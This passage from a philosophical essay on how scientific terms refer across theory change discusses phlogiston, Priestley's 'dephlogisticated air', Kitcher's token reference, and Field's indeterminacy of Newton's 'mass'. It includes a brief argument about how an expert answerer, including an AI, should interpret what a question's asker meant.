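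Hao doubts that their care is sufficient. Early physicists firmly believed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at every moment, and quantum mechanics denies it. Her remedy is to put the experiment into the description. D should state the causal properties that scientists ascribed to the thing together with the conditions under which it showed them, including instructions for building the apparatus. A cloud chamber, in which charged particles leave trails of droplets, is much too coarse to reveal the limits that quantum mechanics sets. Within such a chamber, electrons behave as if they had definite positions and momenta, and this remains true under today's physics. The physicists of the time didn't know where their theory would break down, but they did know how to build the chamber. (Sébastien Rivat's rival proposal ties the description to the range of conditions over which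 the theory itself is accurate.)

Hao argues that no list of conditions helps with "phlogiston", since nothing is both a component of all combustible bodies and released from them to cause burning. This seems right about the theory as a whole, although the case is closer than she makes it sound. Charcoal burning on an open hearth loses nearly all its weight and gives off an invisible gas, so something would come close to fitting a description that covered only charcoal on hearths. The word fails to refer because chemists ascribed the same substance to charcoal, sulphur and metals. Her test therefore still depends on a judgement about which claims belong in D.

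Hoefer and Martí reject the idea that any core description must be true. They point to the neutrino, which physicists proposed to explain energy that seemed to go missing when certain atomic nuclei decay. Physicists did not think the neutrino caused the decay, so it is doubtful that it meets Psillos's condition about causes. (Hao replies that experimenters had already studied the decay closely, so the word was linked to some known phenomena.) By the late 1950s physicists also regarded having no mass as central to what a neutrino is, but when they found in 1998 that neutrinos have mass, nobody concluded that neutrinos did not exist.

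Hoefer and Martí argue that naming is a process that can take years, not a single ceremony. During it, a community acquires what Hoefer and Martí call epistemic handles on a thing, which are ways to detect it, produce more of it, block it or measure it. Once people agree on enough of these, the word has an established use, and they can drop the description they started with. Chemists seemed to have handles on phlogiston, but these failed as experiments improved, so the word never acquired an established use. If someone had proposed that burning bodies absorb phlogiston rather than release it, chemists might have kept the word, and it would now refer to oxygen.

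On this view, speakers cannot always tell by reflection alone whether they are referring to anything. Hoefer and Martí accept that and compare it to knowledge, which also depends on something outside the knower's head, the truth of what he believes. This result is uncomfortable for a chemist in 1750, but an answerer that holds the successor theory is better off because it has the hindsight he lacked.

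### Leaving it to the experts

Most people who use a word rely on others to know exactly what it applies to. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech. According to Sacramento State's *Putnam*, he argued that his concept of an elm was identical to his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. Putnam (1973) concluded that every community has a division of linguistic labour. Only some speakers can recognise elms or test for gold, and the rest can use the words because they cooperate with those who can. Someone who cannot distinguish chanterelles from porcini can still ask a greengrocer for chanterelles, and a greengrocer who hands over porcini has got the order wrong.

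Tyler Burge extended this in 1979 from words to thoughts. He described a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, for example that he has had it for years in his wrists and fingers. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same history and sensations, in a community where people use "arthritis" for various ailments of the limbs, including his. In that community, his statement would have been true. Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so Burge concluded that what he believes depends partly on how the people around him use words.

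When the doctor corrects him, the first man gives up his belief instead of insisting that he has "arthritis" in his own sense of the word. This is good evidence that he meant the common disease all along, rather than saying something true with a private meaning. It also gives an answerer a reason to treat many odd uses of words as mistakes about the world and not as a private language.

Deference is less help to the man who asked about phlogiston. The experts he relied on in 1750 shared his error, so the word he borrowed from them referred to nothing. Deference could give his word a referent only if he was deferring to experts not yet born. The example of "water" may seem to support this idea, since speakers in 1750 referred to H₂O long before anyone could have told them so. Iikawa and Sasaki, whose 2024 account Hao discusses, do tie reference to the future. They hold that a term refers to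 what satisfies the core description in a later theory, as long as past speakers shared some descriptions with that theory and it can explain why those descriptions picked out the right thing. Hao objects that this leaves out the link between the word and the phenomena that people had observed.

Later scientists can discover what an earlier scientist's word referred to, but their own use of the word doesn't determine it. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli gave the name "neutron" to the then-undetected particle that we now call the neutrino. Two years later James Chadwick used "neutron" for the much heavier particle we call by that name today. If later usage fixed what Pauli had meant, he would have been talking about Chadwick's particle, and he plainly wasn't.

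### Discovery or decision?

This picture assumes that there was always something for later experts to discover. Mark Wilson questioned that in 1982 with a story about islanders who have a word for birds and have never seen an aircraft. If they first see one flying overhead, they may call it a bird, and later feel sure that the word always covered aircraft. If they first find one wrecked in the forest, they may compare it to a house, and later feel sure that no aircraft was ever a bird. Whether they extend "bird" or "house" to aircraft depends on how they happen to encounter the first one, and nothing in their earlier use of "bird" had settled the matter.

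Joseph LaPorte argued in a 2004 book that science does this often. His best-known case is jade. Chinese craftsmen had worked nephrite for thousands of years before a different mineral, jadeite, reached them in quantity from Burma in the eighteenth century. On LaPorte's account, they could tell that the stone was new but came to accept it as jade anyway. They could have refused without misusing the word. Applying the word to both minerals was therefore partly a choice, although we describe it as a discovery when we say that jade "turned out" to be two minerals.

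Papineau reaches a similar conclusion about physics. Scientists once thought that electricity and caloric were both fluids that flow from one body to another. They were wrong about both, yet we say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. He suspects that this difference had more to do with the scientists than with the world, because people keep the words of a line of research if they see themselves as continuing it and drop them if they want to break with it. If he is right, the answer "none" to "How much caloric passes from the stove to the pot?" partly reflects a decision about vocabulary, and the same energy would have warmed the pot if scientists had kept the word "caloric".

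Many corrections are still discoveries. A prospector who mistakes iron pyrites for gold is wrong by a standard that existed before anyone tested his sample. The count of giraffe species involves both discovery and decision. Zoologists discovered how long some populations have been genetically separate, and it was at least partly their decision that this was enough to make them different species.

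### When the expert is the answerer

Suppose an AI knows more biology than any zoologist. It sorts giraffes into seven lineages because this best predicts how they breed and fall ill, and it calls these groups "species". A man asks it how many species of giraffe there are, and by "species" he means whatever the experts mean. If the AI is now the expert, and expert usage settles what he meant, then "seven" is true. But if the AI had sorted giraffes into two groups instead, "two" would have been equally true. An AI that could settle the meaning of questions in this way could never misunderstand one, and it could make a hard question easy by choosing what the question was about.

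Burge's doctor can tell his patient what arthritis is because there is already a practice of using the word, one that he didn't invent and that other doctors could use to correct him. The patient defers to that practice, not to whatever this particular doctor might say. An AI can have the same kind of authority. It may be the only one able to tell whether a damaged tree is an elm, but if it correctly calls the tree an elm, that is because the tree meets a standard the word already had. When the standard leaves a question open, as with jadeite, the AI's greater knowledge doesn't entitle it to choose an answer for the asker and report that choice as a fact.

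Usage can still shift without anyone deciding to change it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but a mistake spread and the name came to refer to the island. If millions of people learn to classify animals from AI systems, "species" could come to refer to the groups those systems use. The systems would then belong to the community whose usage determines what the word refers to, and "seven" could be the correct answer to a question asked after the change. That would not show that people who asked earlier had meant the seven lineages, any more than Pauli had meant Chadwick's neutron.

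An asker can also leave the choice to whoever answers. If he says, "Divide them however your best biology divides them, and tell me how many groups you get", the answer is seven. From the bare question, we can't tell whether he wants that count or the zoologists', and he may never have considered the difference. Papineau suggests finding out which claims define a word for a community by asking its members what they would say if some of those claims proved false. An AI talking with the asker can do that directly, by telling him that the two standards give different numbers and asking which one he needs.

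## Did "phlogiston" ever refer to anything?

The English chemist Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston until he died in 1804, was one of the first people to make oxygen. He called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without its phlogiston. This is a bad description, because there was never any phlogiston to remove. But Priestley kept the gas in jars, put mice in it and breathed it himself, so "dephlogisticated air" seems to have referred to oxygen when he reported on it.

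### What the theory explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl defined phlogiston as the substance that bodies give off when they burn. His followers used it to explain more than fire. When they heated a metal in air, it turned to a dull powder, which they called a calx and chemists now call an oxide. They thought the metal had lost its phlogiston. When they heated the calx with charcoal, which they thought was full of phlogiston, the metal came back, and they inferred that the charcoal had replaced what the metal had lost. They also thought that animals breathed out phlogiston, and that a flame in a closed jar went out and a mouse suffocated once the air could absorb no more of it.

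Chemists used a single substance, phlogiston, to explain burning, calcination, smelting and breathing. Kim (2008), in *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston*, argues that for French chemists it was as real as any other chemical substance. They obtained it through laboratory operations and included it in their table of affinities, which showed how readily substances combine.

The theory had the composition of metals backwards. *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of classic chemistry papers, explains that phlogiston chemists took the calx to be a simple substance and the metal to be calx plus phlogiston. In fact the metal is the simple substance, and the calx is metal plus oxygen. This is why a calx weighs more than the metal it came from, which is hard to explain if the metal has only lost something. But Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* points out that few phlogiston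 chemists ignored the extra weight, and few claimed that phlogiston has negative weight. Several gave the more reasonable reply that a burning metal absorbs something from the air while giving off phlogiston.

### The gas from the red calx

In 1774 Priestley used a large lens to focus sunlight on the red calx of mercury, which chemists now call mercuric oxide. He added no charcoal. The calx turned into mercury and gave off a gas in which a candle burned fiercely. He first took it for nitrous oxide, a gas he already knew, and decided what it was only after further tests in 1775.

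His reasoning was sensible if one grants the theory. A calx has to take up phlogiston to become a metal. This calx had no charcoal to supply it, so the phlogiston must have come from the air. The gas left over was therefore air without phlogiston. It could absorb more phlogiston from a burning candle than common air could, which explained why the candle burned so well.

Consider the sentence "Dephlogisticated air supports burning better than common air". Anyone who repeats the experiment will be inclined to agree with it. But "dephlogisticated air" was short for "the substance that results from removing all the phlogiston from air", and "phlogiston" was short for "the substance given off in all burning". No substance is given off in all burning, so nobody can remove it from air, and the longer phrase describes nothing. (If we read it loosely, as "air that contains no phlogiston", it does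 describe something, namely all the air there is. Then the sentence means that common air supports burning better than common air.)

We could instead translate "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen" wherever it occurs. That makes the sentence true, but Priestley's reasoning no longer supports it. He concluded that the gas was dephlogisticated air *because* the calx had taken phlogiston from it, which is no reason to conclude that it was oxygen.

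### One word, several referents

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a solution in his 1978 paper "Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change" (included in Balashov and Rosenberg's 2002 anthology *Philosophy of Science*). He dropped the assumption, made by both translations, that a word refers to the same thing every time a scientist uses it. Instead, he asked what each token of a word refers to. A token is a single utterance or inscription of a word, so "air is not fixed air" contains two tokens of "air".

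He introduced the idea with a story about a famous millionaire, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impersonator to lead her public life. The impersonator moves to a new town and makes friends with people who have read about Eustacia in the newspapers, and who unknowingly use her name for both women. When one of them promises to introduce a guest to Eustacia Evergreen, he means the millionaire, and he can't keep the promise. When another tells a friend that Eustacia has invited them to go skiing, he means the impersonator.

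According to Kitcher, each use of a word, or token, is the end of a chain of events that starts with an *initiating event*, in which somebody either comes into causal contact with the referent or singles it out with a description. We identify the initiating event by asking which hypothesis about the referent best explains why the speaker said what he did. The *reference potential* of a word, for a given community, is the set of events that can initiate its tokens.

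At first, "dephlogisticated air" could get a referent only through Stahl's description of phlogiston, so every use of the term referred to nothing. Then Priestley wrongly applied it to the gas released by heating the red calx. After that, encounters with the gas could also initiate uses of the term, and those uses referred to oxygen. Other phlogiston chemists followed him because they shared his belief that removing phlogiston from air leaves the same gas as heating the red calx. Kitcher calls a term *theory-laden* when its use depends on a belief of this kind, that different initiating events involve the same thing.

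Kitcher wanted to answer Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who claimed that translation between theories fails. He agreed that modern chemistry has no single term with the same reference potential as "dephlogisticated air". But he held that a modern chemist can still work out what the term referred to each time it was used. Antoine Lavoisier, who replaced phlogiston with oxygen, could do so at the time, because Priestley had stated the belief that linked the two uses.

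In *Genes* (1982), Kitcher explained how a scientist could slide between uses without being careless. Scientists, he wrote, try to follow three maxims:

- Conformity: refer to what others refer to.
- Naturalism: refer to natural kinds, such as gold or oxygen, which exist whether or not anyone has classified them.
- Clarity: refer to what you can specify.

The maxims can conflict, and a scientist may prioritize different ones at different times without consciously choosing. Kitcher imagined two scientists who introduce a word with the same description. One would drop the description if it turned out not to fit a natural kind, because he cares most about Naturalism, while the other cares most about Clarity and would keep it regardless.

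### Priestley's sentences one at a time

After his tests, Priestley asked how the new air came to be "so much dephlogisticated". His words "this new species of air" refer to oxygen, since he had a sample in front of him. But when he called it dephlogisticated, he meant, following Stahl's theory, that it had lost the substance bodies give off when they burn. On Kitcher's account, this use of the word gets its meaning from Stahl's description and refers to nothing, so Priestley said something false about oxygen.

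Later Priestley reported that mice had lived in dephlogisticated air, and that when he breathed it himself his chest felt "peculiarly light and easy for some time afterwards". He said this because of what happened when he inhaled the contents of a jar, and the jar contained oxygen. Stahl's definition would be an odd way to explain the remark. So this use of "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen, and for all we know the report is true.

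Henry Cavendish exploded mixtures of "inflammable air" and "dephlogisticated air" and obtained water. He was describing hydrogen and oxygen, and he was right about what they make. (Some of his samples produced a little nitric acid as well, because nitrogen had contaminated the oxygen.)

Even "phlogiston" itself may sometimes have referred to something. For a time Priestley and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan believed that inflammable air was pure phlogiston, and they recorded its properties under that name. Kitcher takes those uses of "phlogiston" to refer to hydrogen. He interprets comparisons differently. Chemists since Stahl had ranked metals by how easily they burn. When they called one metal "richer in phlogiston" than another, Kitcher thinks they meant what we mean by saying that it has a greater affinity for oxygen.

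Lavoisier's own vocabulary contained a similar mistake. He coined "oxygen" from the Greek for "acid" and "generator" because he thought it made acids acidic. As Chang notes, critics soon pointed to muriatic acid, from which nobody could extract oxygen. Lavoisier expected better techniques to succeed, but the acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. Still, nobody concludes that "oxygen" refers to nothing. Chemists had jars of the gas, so they could drop the false description and keep the word. They could have done the same with "dephlogisticated air".

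### Can anyone sort the tokens?

Kitcher thinks Priestley concluded from his experiments that "dephlogisticated air supports burning better than common air", which makes the sentence a truth about oxygen. But Priestley could also have derived it from his theory, which implies that air without phlogiston has more room for the phlogiston that a burning candle gives off. In that case "dephlogisticated air" would refer to nothing. Priestley believed the sentence for both reasons. The philosopher Christina McLeish calls the task of telling uses of a term that refer from uses that don't the discrimination problem, and she argues that Kitcher cannot solve it.

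If we say that oxygen best explains the sentence because we know that the jar held oxygen, then whether Priestley's word referred depends on what modern chemists believe. But Kitcher had promised to explain Priestley's words through Priestley's own beliefs, under what he called the principle of humanity. This principle says we should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world much as ours do.

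Priestley's contact with the gas isn't enough, without help from anyone's beliefs, to determine what his word referred to. The qua problem arises again here, because he was in contact with oxygen, but also with a gas, with something that supports burning, and with a slightly impure mixture.

Kitcher's story of the two scientists suggests asking whether Priestley, if he had come to believe that phlogiston did not exist, would have kept the name "dephlogisticated air" for the gas or decided that there was no such thing. McLeish doubts that there is a fact about what he would have done. Even if there is, she sees no reason why it should determine what he referred to in 1775. The historical record is little help, because Priestley knew Lavoisier's arguments for years and never accepted them.

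Stathis Psillos made a related objection in 1997, which Brigandt (2005) quotes in *An Alternative to Kitcher's Theory of Conceptual Progress*. Priestley intended to refer both to the gas in the jar and to whatever fitted his theory. He thought these were the same thing, so neither intention dominated the other. He would have made the same judgements about the gas whichever way he picked it out, so we can't tell from them which way he used.

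These objections seem right about the sentence on burning, but they count less against the report on breathing. That report is true whether Priestley's token referred to oxygen in general or just to the contents of that jar. Even if the token was empty, the report might have conveyed a truth, as the remark about the man with the martini did. Kitcher takes our feeling that Priestley told us something true about the gas as evidence that Priestley's word referred to it. That evidence is weaker if an empty description can also convey a truth.

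Brigandt objects more broadly that Kitcher's theory, like Psillos's causal descriptivism, has to separate the beliefs that fix a word's referent from the rest, and that Kitcher never explains exactly how to do this. Brigandt also doubts that reference explains what historians most want to know. If we establish that Priestley and Lavoisier were both talking about oxygen, we can say which of them was right, but we haven't shown that either of them knew they were talking about the same thing, or that chemists had good reasons to change their minds.

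He proposes studying concepts through the inferences and explanations they support. His example is the gene, but the method suits phlogiston well. A chemist who believed that a powder was rich in phlogiston would infer that it would burn, that it would spoil the air in a closed jar and that it could turn a calx back into a metal. These inferences were mostly good, but the chemist might also make the bad inference that a metal should lose weight when it turned to calx. Someone who has to answer a phlogiston chemist's question can use this list without first deciding whether the word referred. But they can't use it to decide whether "There is phlogiston in this log" is true.

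### Fire, hydrogen or a pattern

Most philosophers think "phlogiston" referred to nothing, whether or not "dephlogisticated air" referred to something. Stahl's definition supports them, since it requires a single substance that leaves every burning body, and there is none. Lavoisier saw a worse problem than a false definition. In the essay translated in *Lavoisier's "Reflections on phlogiston" I* (2015), he argued that French chemists had replaced Stahl's theory with several systems that conceived of phlogiston in incompatible ways. They could not agree on a consistent account of its weight or its ability to pass through glass. According to *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston*, its last defenders used the word even more broadly, for a whole conception of chemistry that they thought Lavoisier's reliance on weighing would destroy.

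Lewowicz (2009), in *The Purloined Referent*, argues against the usual view that "phlogiston" referred to nothing. She claims that it always referred to fire matter, a natural substance, and that Lavoisier dropped the word but kept the substance under the name "caloric". Lavoisier's 1777 paper on combustion gives some support for a link, since it still includes a "matter of fire", which *Elements and Atoms* treats as a step from phlogiston to caloric.

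But Lavoisier did more than rename phlogiston. Phlogiston was supposed to be in the log and leave it during burning, whereas Lavoisier held that the heat comes out of the oxygen gas. More importantly, caloric doesn't exist either, so if the two words named the same supposed substance, neither refers to anything. Lewowicz may be right about what Lavoisier was doing, but this doesn't give "phlogiston" a referent.

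Hydrogen is a plausible referent for a few of Priestley's uses of "phlogiston", but a poor one for the word in general. Priestley and Kirwan had good reason to think hydrogen was phlogiston, because it burns and metals seem to release it when they dissolve in acid, though it actually comes from the acid. However, charcoal was supposed to be full of phlogiston, and it is nearly all carbon.

The philosopher James Ladyman thinks phlogiston theory also described a real pattern, which chemists now call oxidation and reduction. He is a structural realist, which means roughly that he thinks successful science gets relations right even when it is wrong about objects. When charcoal turns a calx back into a metal, the charcoal is oxidised and the calx is reduced, and neither can happen without the other. Phlogiston chemists described the same pairing when they said that the charcoal gave up phlogiston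 and the calx received it.

Cavendish showed in 1784 how closely the two descriptions could match. By then he thought that dephlogisticated air was water without its phlogiston. Write D for dephlogisticated air, W for water and P for phlogiston:

D = W − P

Now let a metal M combine with dephlogisticated air:

M + D = (M − P) + W

The left side is Lavoisier's account, in which the metal gains oxygen, and on the right side the metal loses phlogiston and gains water. Both give the same total weight, so nobody can choose between them by weighing the calx. Cavendish thought it would be very hard to decide between them by experiment, and he kept phlogiston because it explained the phenomena at least as well. Chang thinks this was a fair assessment at the time. Lavoisier's theory also had failures. He held that the heat of combustion came from oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without any around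 it.

Electrons are a poor candidate for what "phlogiston" referred to, even though metals do give them up when they rust. The theory was supposed to explain why a log burns and a brick doesn't, but a brick contains about as many electrons per kilogram as a log. There is a real pattern in how substances react with each other, but it gives a meaning to "richer in phlogiston than" more easily than it gives a referent to "phlogiston".

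### What the verdicts mean for a question asked today

Suppose someone now asks, "How much phlogiston does this log contain?" If the word refers to nothing, "none" is true only on Russell's wide reading. Kitcher would probably agree that this token refers to nothing, because the asker has no jar of gas in front of him and the word's reference therefore depends on Stahl's description. But if a reader of Priestley asks how long a mouse could live in a litre of dephlogisticated air, Kitcher would let us treat this as a question about oxygen and answer with a length of time.

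If "phlogiston" means hydrogen, as Kirwan held, the question about the log also has a numerical answer. Dry wood is about 6% hydrogen by weight, so a one-kilogram log contains about 60 grams, all of it in compounds. On Lewowicz's view, the question is about fire matter, and answering it raises the same difficulty as answering a question about the caloric that passes from the stove to the pot.

If the asker wants the pattern, we can tell him how much oxygen the log would take up as it burned. A kilogram of dry wood takes up about 1.4 kilograms, a kilogram of charcoal more than 2.5 kilograms, a kilogram of copper about a quarter of a kilogram, and a brick none. This agrees with the old view that charcoal is rich in phlogiston and copper is poor in it. But chemists also ranked metals as richer or poorer in phlogiston by how easily they burn, and a metal that burns easily need not take up much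 oxygen. So even an answerer who accepts the pattern has to ask which of the two quantities the question is about.

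## What did Newton's word "mass" refer to?

Modern chemistry has no substance that fits what chemists once believed about phlogiston, but relativity has two quantities that each fit much of what Newton believed about mass. At the speeds he knew, these two quantities are almost exactly equal.

### Two quantities in place of one

A body's proper mass m, also called its rest mass, is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass M is m multiplied by a factor that grows with its speed v:

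M = γm, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. For a body at rest, γ is 1. At 60% of the speed of light it is 1.25, so a body with a proper mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

At 30 metres per second, the speed of a fast car, the two differ by about 5 parts in 10¹⁵, or five trillionths of a gram for a 1 kg body. Even for Halley's comet at its fastest, about 54 kilometres per second, they differ by less than 2 parts in 100 million. McGee (2005), in *Two Conceptions of Truth*, remarks that nobody would have noticed such a small discrepancy without a theory to direct the search.

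Newton believed two things about mass that relativity separates:

1. A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity.
2. A body's mass is the same in every frame of reference, that is, for every observer, however the body moves relative to them.

In relativity a body's momentum is γmv, where m is its proper mass and γm is its relativistic mass. Relativistic mass therefore makes the first belief, that momentum is mass times velocity, true. But it changes with speed, so it makes the second belief, that mass stays the same at any speed, false. Proper mass doesn't change with speed, so it makes the second belief true, but it makes the first false. At 60% of the speed of light, proper mass times velocity is only four-fifths of the body's actual momentum.

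### Why there may be no fact about which he meant

Field's claim that the word partially referred to both quantities comes from *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). The reasoning is easiest to follow in an example from Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight, which is the pull of gravity on it. People said "heavier than" almost entirely of things on the earth's surface, where the more massive of two objects also weighs more. Some of what they said suggests that they meant mass and some that they meant weight, and Field thinks the evidence for each is about equally strong. No third relation fits better. If "heavier than" referred to nothing, then nobody before Newton said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which is hard to believe. Field concludes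 that the phrase "sort of stood for" both relations.

Gravity on the moon is about a sixth as strong as on the earth. A 3 kg stone on the moon has more mass than a 1 kg stone on the earth but weighs only half as much, so there is no fact about whether it is heavier in the old sense. A 10 kg stone on the moon has more mass and weighs more than the stone on the earth, so it is heavier whichever relation we choose.

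Field thinks Einstein did to "more massive than" what Newton had done to "heavier than". Each candidate for "mass" satisfies one of Newton's two beliefs. Newton's measurements can't favour either candidate, because the two matched in everything he measured. As with "heavier than", it is hard to believe that the word referred to nothing.

Perhaps there is a fact about which one he meant, but we can't find it out. Timothy Williamson holds a similar view about vague words. He thinks there is an exact point at which a person becomes rich, though nobody can know where it is. Field calls such a position "beyond belief", because it confuses a fact that nobody can check with the absence of a fact. He points out that the physicist Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify.

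Mathematics has a clearer example of a word whose reference is unsettled. Suppose an isolated group of English speakers reinvents complex numbers and writes "/" and "\" for the two square roots of −1, which we call i and −i. Nothing could show which of their symbols means our i, since i and −i have exactly the same mathematical structure. It would be odd to insist that one translation is correct anyway. "Mass" is less clear-cut because its two candidate referents differ, so something in Newton's usage might still have favoured one of them.

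If nothing settled what Newton's word "mass" referred to, an answerer can't solve the problem by knowing more. McGee argues that when our use of a word leaves a case open, even an omniscient being can't say whether the word applies.

### Testing a sentence on both candidates

On Field's account, we evaluate a sentence containing "mass" twice, first taking the word to refer to proper mass throughout and then to relativistic mass throughout. The sentence is true if it comes out true both times, false if it comes out false both times, and otherwise neither true nor false. When several words have more than one candidate referent, we evaluate the sentence under every admissible assignment of referents to those words.

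| Sentence | If "mass" is proper mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earth has more mass than the moon | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Mass is the same in every frame | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same in every frame | False | False | False |

The last sentence is false even though it joins two claims that are neither true nor false, because each candidate makes one of the two claims false. It would be true with "or" in place of "and". A historian can therefore say that Newton's mechanics contained an error without saying which of these two beliefs was mistaken.

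Under the rule, some single Newtonian laws are also false. One is that force equals mass times acceleration. According to formulas in Rivadulla's *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (2004), pushing a moving body along its direction of travel takes a force of γ³ma, while pushing it sideways takes γma. For a 1 kg body at 60% of the speed of light, force divided by acceleration is 1.95 kg in the first case and 1.25 kg in the second, so neither candidate for what "mass" referred to makes the law true in general. Einstein defined two masses of this sort in 1905, "longitudinal" and "transverse", but he later avoided the whole idea, as Petkov notes in *On Relativistic Mass*.

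McGee argues that ordinary logic still works when some sentences are neither true nor false. On this account, an inference is good if it preserves truth under every acceptable interpretation of the words, and all the standard inferences do. Newtonians could therefore reason validly about mass for two centuries, even though the word had two candidate referents.

Priestley had a jar of gas as well as a false description, so different events could fix the referents of different tokens of "dephlogisticated air". Kitcher sorted the tokens on that basis. Newton's tokens of "mass" can't be sorted this way, because every body he handled had both relativistic mass and proper mass, and no such event connected him with only one of them. If "mass" referred to relativistic mass in the momentum law and to proper mass in the claim about frames, both claims would be true, but Newton's contact with bodies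 gives no basis for assigning the referents that way.

### Kuhn's reason for saying it was neither

Physicists usually say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's at speeds far below that of light. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn called this derivation "spurious". He argued that the derived equations look like Newton's, but "mass" in them still refers to Einstein's quantity, which is convertible with energy, whereas Newton's mass is conserved. Kuhn allowed that one can measure the two in the same way at low speeds, but held that even then we must not think of them as the same. Paul Feyerabend also denied that rest mass is Newton's mass.

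If relativity is true, nothing is exactly as Kuhn describes Newtonian mass, so it is hard to see what the word could have referred to. On that view it isn't true that the earth has more Newtonian mass than the moon, and Einstein never contradicted Newton because he was discussing something else. Field's rule avoids both results by counting the sentence about the earth and the moon as true and the conjunction of Newton's two beliefs as false in Newton's own sense of "mass".

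Norton (2010) argues in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that Kuhn's reasoning works only if a word has many possible referents, so close together that a slight change of theory moves the word from one to the next. He uses the example of counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, Newton's and Einstein's theories give the moon masses that differ too little to matter. Norton concludes that both theories refer to the same property, since no other property is close enough for either to refer to.

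Norton's argument is a good reply to Kuhn, but "mass" is an awkward example for it. The argument shows that the word could have referred to something despite Newton's errors, but not which thing it referred to. Relativity has two candidates, and for slow bodies they differ by too little for any instrument to detect.

Bishop (1991), in *Why the Semantic Incommensurability Thesis Is Self-Defeating*, points out that people can use a word without committing to any theory of what it names. Someone who says there is light in a room need not mean Newton's particles or his rivals' waves. A grocer who compares the masses of two sacks of flour assumes nothing about what happens near the speed of light. So a Newtonian and a relativist can share a concept of mass and disagree about the same sack. But because this concept leaves out how fast bodies behave, it fits both candidates for what "mass" referred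 to equally well, as Field would expect.

### The case for proper mass

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that there is strong evidence that Newton's "mass" referred to what relativists call proper mass. Rivadulla thinks they were basically right. He notes that a body's energy E and momentum p both vary from one frame to another, but that one combination of them does not:

m²c² = (E/c)² − p²

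The m in this formula is proper mass. Mass is therefore a fixed property of a body, like its electric charge, as Newton thought. However, Field had already granted that proper mass fits Newton's belief that mass is the same in every frame of reference. He doubted whether this belief mattered more than the one about momentum in determining what the word referred to.

Newton defined the quantity of matter as a measure that arises from density and volume together. In the translation that *Most Famous Equation* (2013) quotes, he wrote that he meant this quantity whenever he used the word "mass". Throwing a stone doesn't add matter to it, so his definition seems to favour proper mass.

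But quantities of matter should also add up, and proper masses often don't. Suppose two bodies, each with a proper mass of 1 kg, fly apart in opposite directions at 60% of the speed of light. Their momenta cancel, and the formula above gives the pair a proper mass of 2.5 kg, not 2 kg. Their relativistic masses do add up, at 1.25 kg each and 2.5 kg for the pair. Okun, in *Photons, Clocks, Gravity and the Concept of Mass*, accepts that the masses of moving bodies, in the modern sense, don't add up and that mass doesn't measure an amount of matter. So each candidate fits part of Newton's definition. Hubert (2015), in *Quantity of Matter or Intrinsic Property*, argues that mass as a measure of the quantity of matter is ill-defined even within Newtonian mechanics.

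Proper mass has a better defence on momentum. Newton thought time passes at the same rate for everybody, so he had no reason to specify whose clock a velocity depends on. In relativity, a clock that travels with the body runs slow. If we divide the distance the body covers by the time on its own clock, we get γv instead of v. For a body moving at 60% of the speed of light, γv is 75% of the speed of light. Proper mass times γv is γmv, which is the body's momentum in relativity. So if "velocity" means γv, proper mass makes both of Newton's beliefs true.

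"Velocity" now has two candidates as well, and the verdicts depend on which combinations we allow. If we allow only the two pairs that give the right momentum (relativistic mass with v, and proper mass with γv), then "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true, and the conjunction of Newton's beliefs is neither true nor false. Field's later paper allows for candidates that are tied together in this way. But astronomers and gunners timed moving bodies with clocks that stayed with the observer, which is a good reason to take "velocity" to refer to v and keep the verdicts in the table.

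### Can a later convention show what Newton meant?

Most particle physicists now use "mass" to mean only proper mass. Okun wrote in *The Concept of Mass* (1989) that modern relativity has only one mass, "the Newtonian mass *m*", which does not vary with velocity. Physics Today's *Whence the Force of F = ma* likewise treats mass as an intrinsic property that is the same for every proton. If Okun is right to call this mass Newtonian, Newton meant proper mass.

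But physicists haven't always talked this way, and some still don't. Lorentz proposed in 1899 that mass depends on velocity, and Pauli helped spread the idea with his 1921 book on relativity. As late as 1962, Max Born wrote that a body's mass becomes infinite at the speed of light. *On the concept of relativistic mass* (2007) argues that dropping the concept damages students' understanding of relativity, while *The Concept of Mass in the Einstein Year* compares attachment to it with a virus.

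The current convention determines what physicists mean by "mass" today, but not what Newton meant by it. He died in 1727, and what he meant can't have changed since. If the current convention decided what he had meant, Born could have used his own convention to claim, with equal right, that Newton meant relativistic mass. Similarly, physicists later settled on "neutron" as the name for Chadwick's particle, but this didn't change what Pauli had meant by the word.

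The reasons for the convention are better evidence than the convention itself. Relativistic mass is a body's total energy divided by the constant c², so physicists who have the word "energy" hardly need another term for it. In a 1948 letter, Einstein wrote that the mass of a moving body can't be clearly defined and that it is better to keep to rest mass. If Newton wanted above all to name a basic property of bodies, whatever it turned out to be, these facts favour rest mass, even though he couldn't have known them. As McGee observes, one could then say that "mass" always meant rest mass and that some measurements were wrong because fast bodies seem heavier than they are.

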